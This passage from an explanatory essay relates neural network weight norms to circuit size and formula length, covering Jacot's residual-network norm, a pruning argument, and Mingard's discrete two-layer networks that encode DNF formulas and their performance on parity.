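For networks without loops, the natural counterpart of a program is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, whose size is the number of gates. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2026) relates circuit size to a norm on residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to the numbers it receives instead of replacing them.

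The norm is a weighted version of L1. Its simplest form, R, is the sum of each weight's size times the output's sensitivity to that weight. The proofs use a more complicated measure, which is at least half of R and also accounts for how much later layers amplify a change. Rescaling a ReLU neuron leaves R unchanged. For example, a neuron with incoming weight 10 and outgoing weight 0.1 gives 1 on the input 1. The output's sensitivity to the first weight is 0.1 and to the second is 10, so each contributes 1 to R. If both weights are 1 instead, each still contributes 1.

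A network with a small R can lose most of its weights without changing its output much. The heuristic argument is short:

1. Let cᵢ be weight i's contribution to R. Replace the weight by a random multiple of itself that is often zero but has the right average. If it survives with probability at most λᵢ, the squared error it adds is about cᵢ²/λᵢ.
2. Set λᵢ = Rcᵢ/ε², where ε is the error we can accept. The squared errors then add up to ε², and the λᵢ add up to R²/ε².

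So about R²/ε² weights are enough, however large the original network was. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000.

Jacot also proves a bound in the other direction, by building a residual network from a circuit, but the two bounds don't quite match. For example, a sufficiently smooth function might need a circuit of about ε^(−1.5) gates, or 1,000 gates for an error of 0.01. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the corresponding network has an R of about ε^(−0.5), which is 10. Pruning that network gives a circuit of 10²/0.01² = 1,000,000 gates. Minimizing the norm is therefore only guaranteed to find a circuit whose size is at most about the square of the minimum. Jacot suspects that the gap is this wide only when the circuit's intermediate values are very irregular, and it is much narrower for functions built up from smooth steps.

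The norm also increases with roughness, which circuit size doesn't measure. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 can be computed with few gates, but a network's output is continuous, so no network, whatever its norm, can stay within 0.4 of the function everywhere. For an input between 0 and 1, the measure used in the proofs is at least as large as the function's steepest slope. The sawtooth with slopes of ±1,024 has a short description, but this measure is at least 1,024 for it.

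Counting gates is a discrete problem, and no known method for finding the smallest circuit does much better than brute force. Jacot hopes the norm makes this easier. If the number of gates needed to reach error ε grows faster than 1/ε², the complexity of a sum of functions is at most a constant times the sum of their complexities, however many functions there are. This is because sampling can approximate the sum using many rough circuits and only a few accurate ones. The bound makes the problem convex up to a constant, much as the L1 norm gives a convex problem for linear models. Jacot has not shown that gradient descent exploits this convexity, and ordinary weight decay doesn't multiply weights by their sensitivities.

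Circuit size and program length differ greatly when a program's running time is much greater than its length. Parity is an extreme case because its program is one line long but takes about a million steps on a million-bit input.

### Networks that are logical formulas

In one small class of networks, norm and description length agree exactly, not just in a limit. *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks with discrete weights and matches them one to one with logical formulas. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) gives the details.

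Each weight in the first layer is −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden neuron computes one clause, such as "x₁ is set and x₂ is not", and the output neuron computes whether any clause is true. For this example, the weights are 1 and −1 and the bias is 0, so the neuron outputs 1 on the input (1, 0) and 0 on the other three inputs. The network therefore represents a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF). Each occurrence of a variable in the formula corresponds to one non-zero weight, so L0, L1 and squared L2 of the first layer all equal the formula's length. The smallest norm for a function is therefore the length of its shortest DNF, where a NOT in front of the whole formula doesn't add to this length.

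DNF is a poor language for parity, however, because it needs a separate clause for every input with an odd number of ones. The shortest formula for the parity of k bits has length k · 2^(k−1), which is 32 for four bits, 448 for seven and about 10 million for twenty. Norm and description length agree exactly here, but DNF has no loops or intermediate results, so the description can be vastly longer than the shortest program.

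Mingard tested what this does to learning with seven input bits, training on 16 to 96 of the 128 possible inputs. The weights are discrete, so a random sampling procedure replaced gradient descent. Weight decay multiplied the probability of each function by roughly e^(−λ × length). With λ = 0.01, that favours four-bit parity over seven-bit parity by a factor of about 64, in addition to any bias the network already has. With weight decay, the network learned four-bit parity perfectly and ended with exactly the eight clauses of the shortest formula. Decay improved test accuracy on parities of up to four bits but wasn't enough for the network to learn longer ones, and on seven-bit parity more training data lowered test accuracy.

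Random weights also produced functions with short formulas more often in these networks, which is more encouraging than Musat's result for networks of unlimited size. But parities came up much less often than other functions with formulas of the same length, so even here a function's minimum norm didn't determine how likely random weights were to produce it.

### Why the earlier cases fall outside the theorem

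The table lists each disagreement from earlier sections with either the assumption of Musat's theorem that fails or the question the theorem leaves open.

| Cause of disagreement | Failed assumption or open question | Under the theorem's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading a weight over many copies | The weights have no smallest size | Each copy adds at least one step |
| Normalization layers that cancel the scale of the weights | The theorem's transformer has no such layers, and its weights can't shrink indefinitely | A non-zero weight can shrink only to one step |
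| Low-norm lookup tables | The weights shrink as dimensions are added, and a short rule is outside the limit of long programs | Storing n random bits takes at least about n/log₂ n steps for large n |
| Parity | The program is too short for an asymptotic result, and a network without loops can't reuse its circuit | A loop can reuse one small circuit at any input length |
| Choice of frequencies in modular addition | Every exact circuit computes the same function, so program length can't separate them | The theorem estimates the smallest norm but doesn't identify the circuit that has it |
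| Digits hidden in a small weight | The weights have unlimited precision | With steps of 1/16 and a maximum of 1, a weight has 33 possible values, or about 5 bits |
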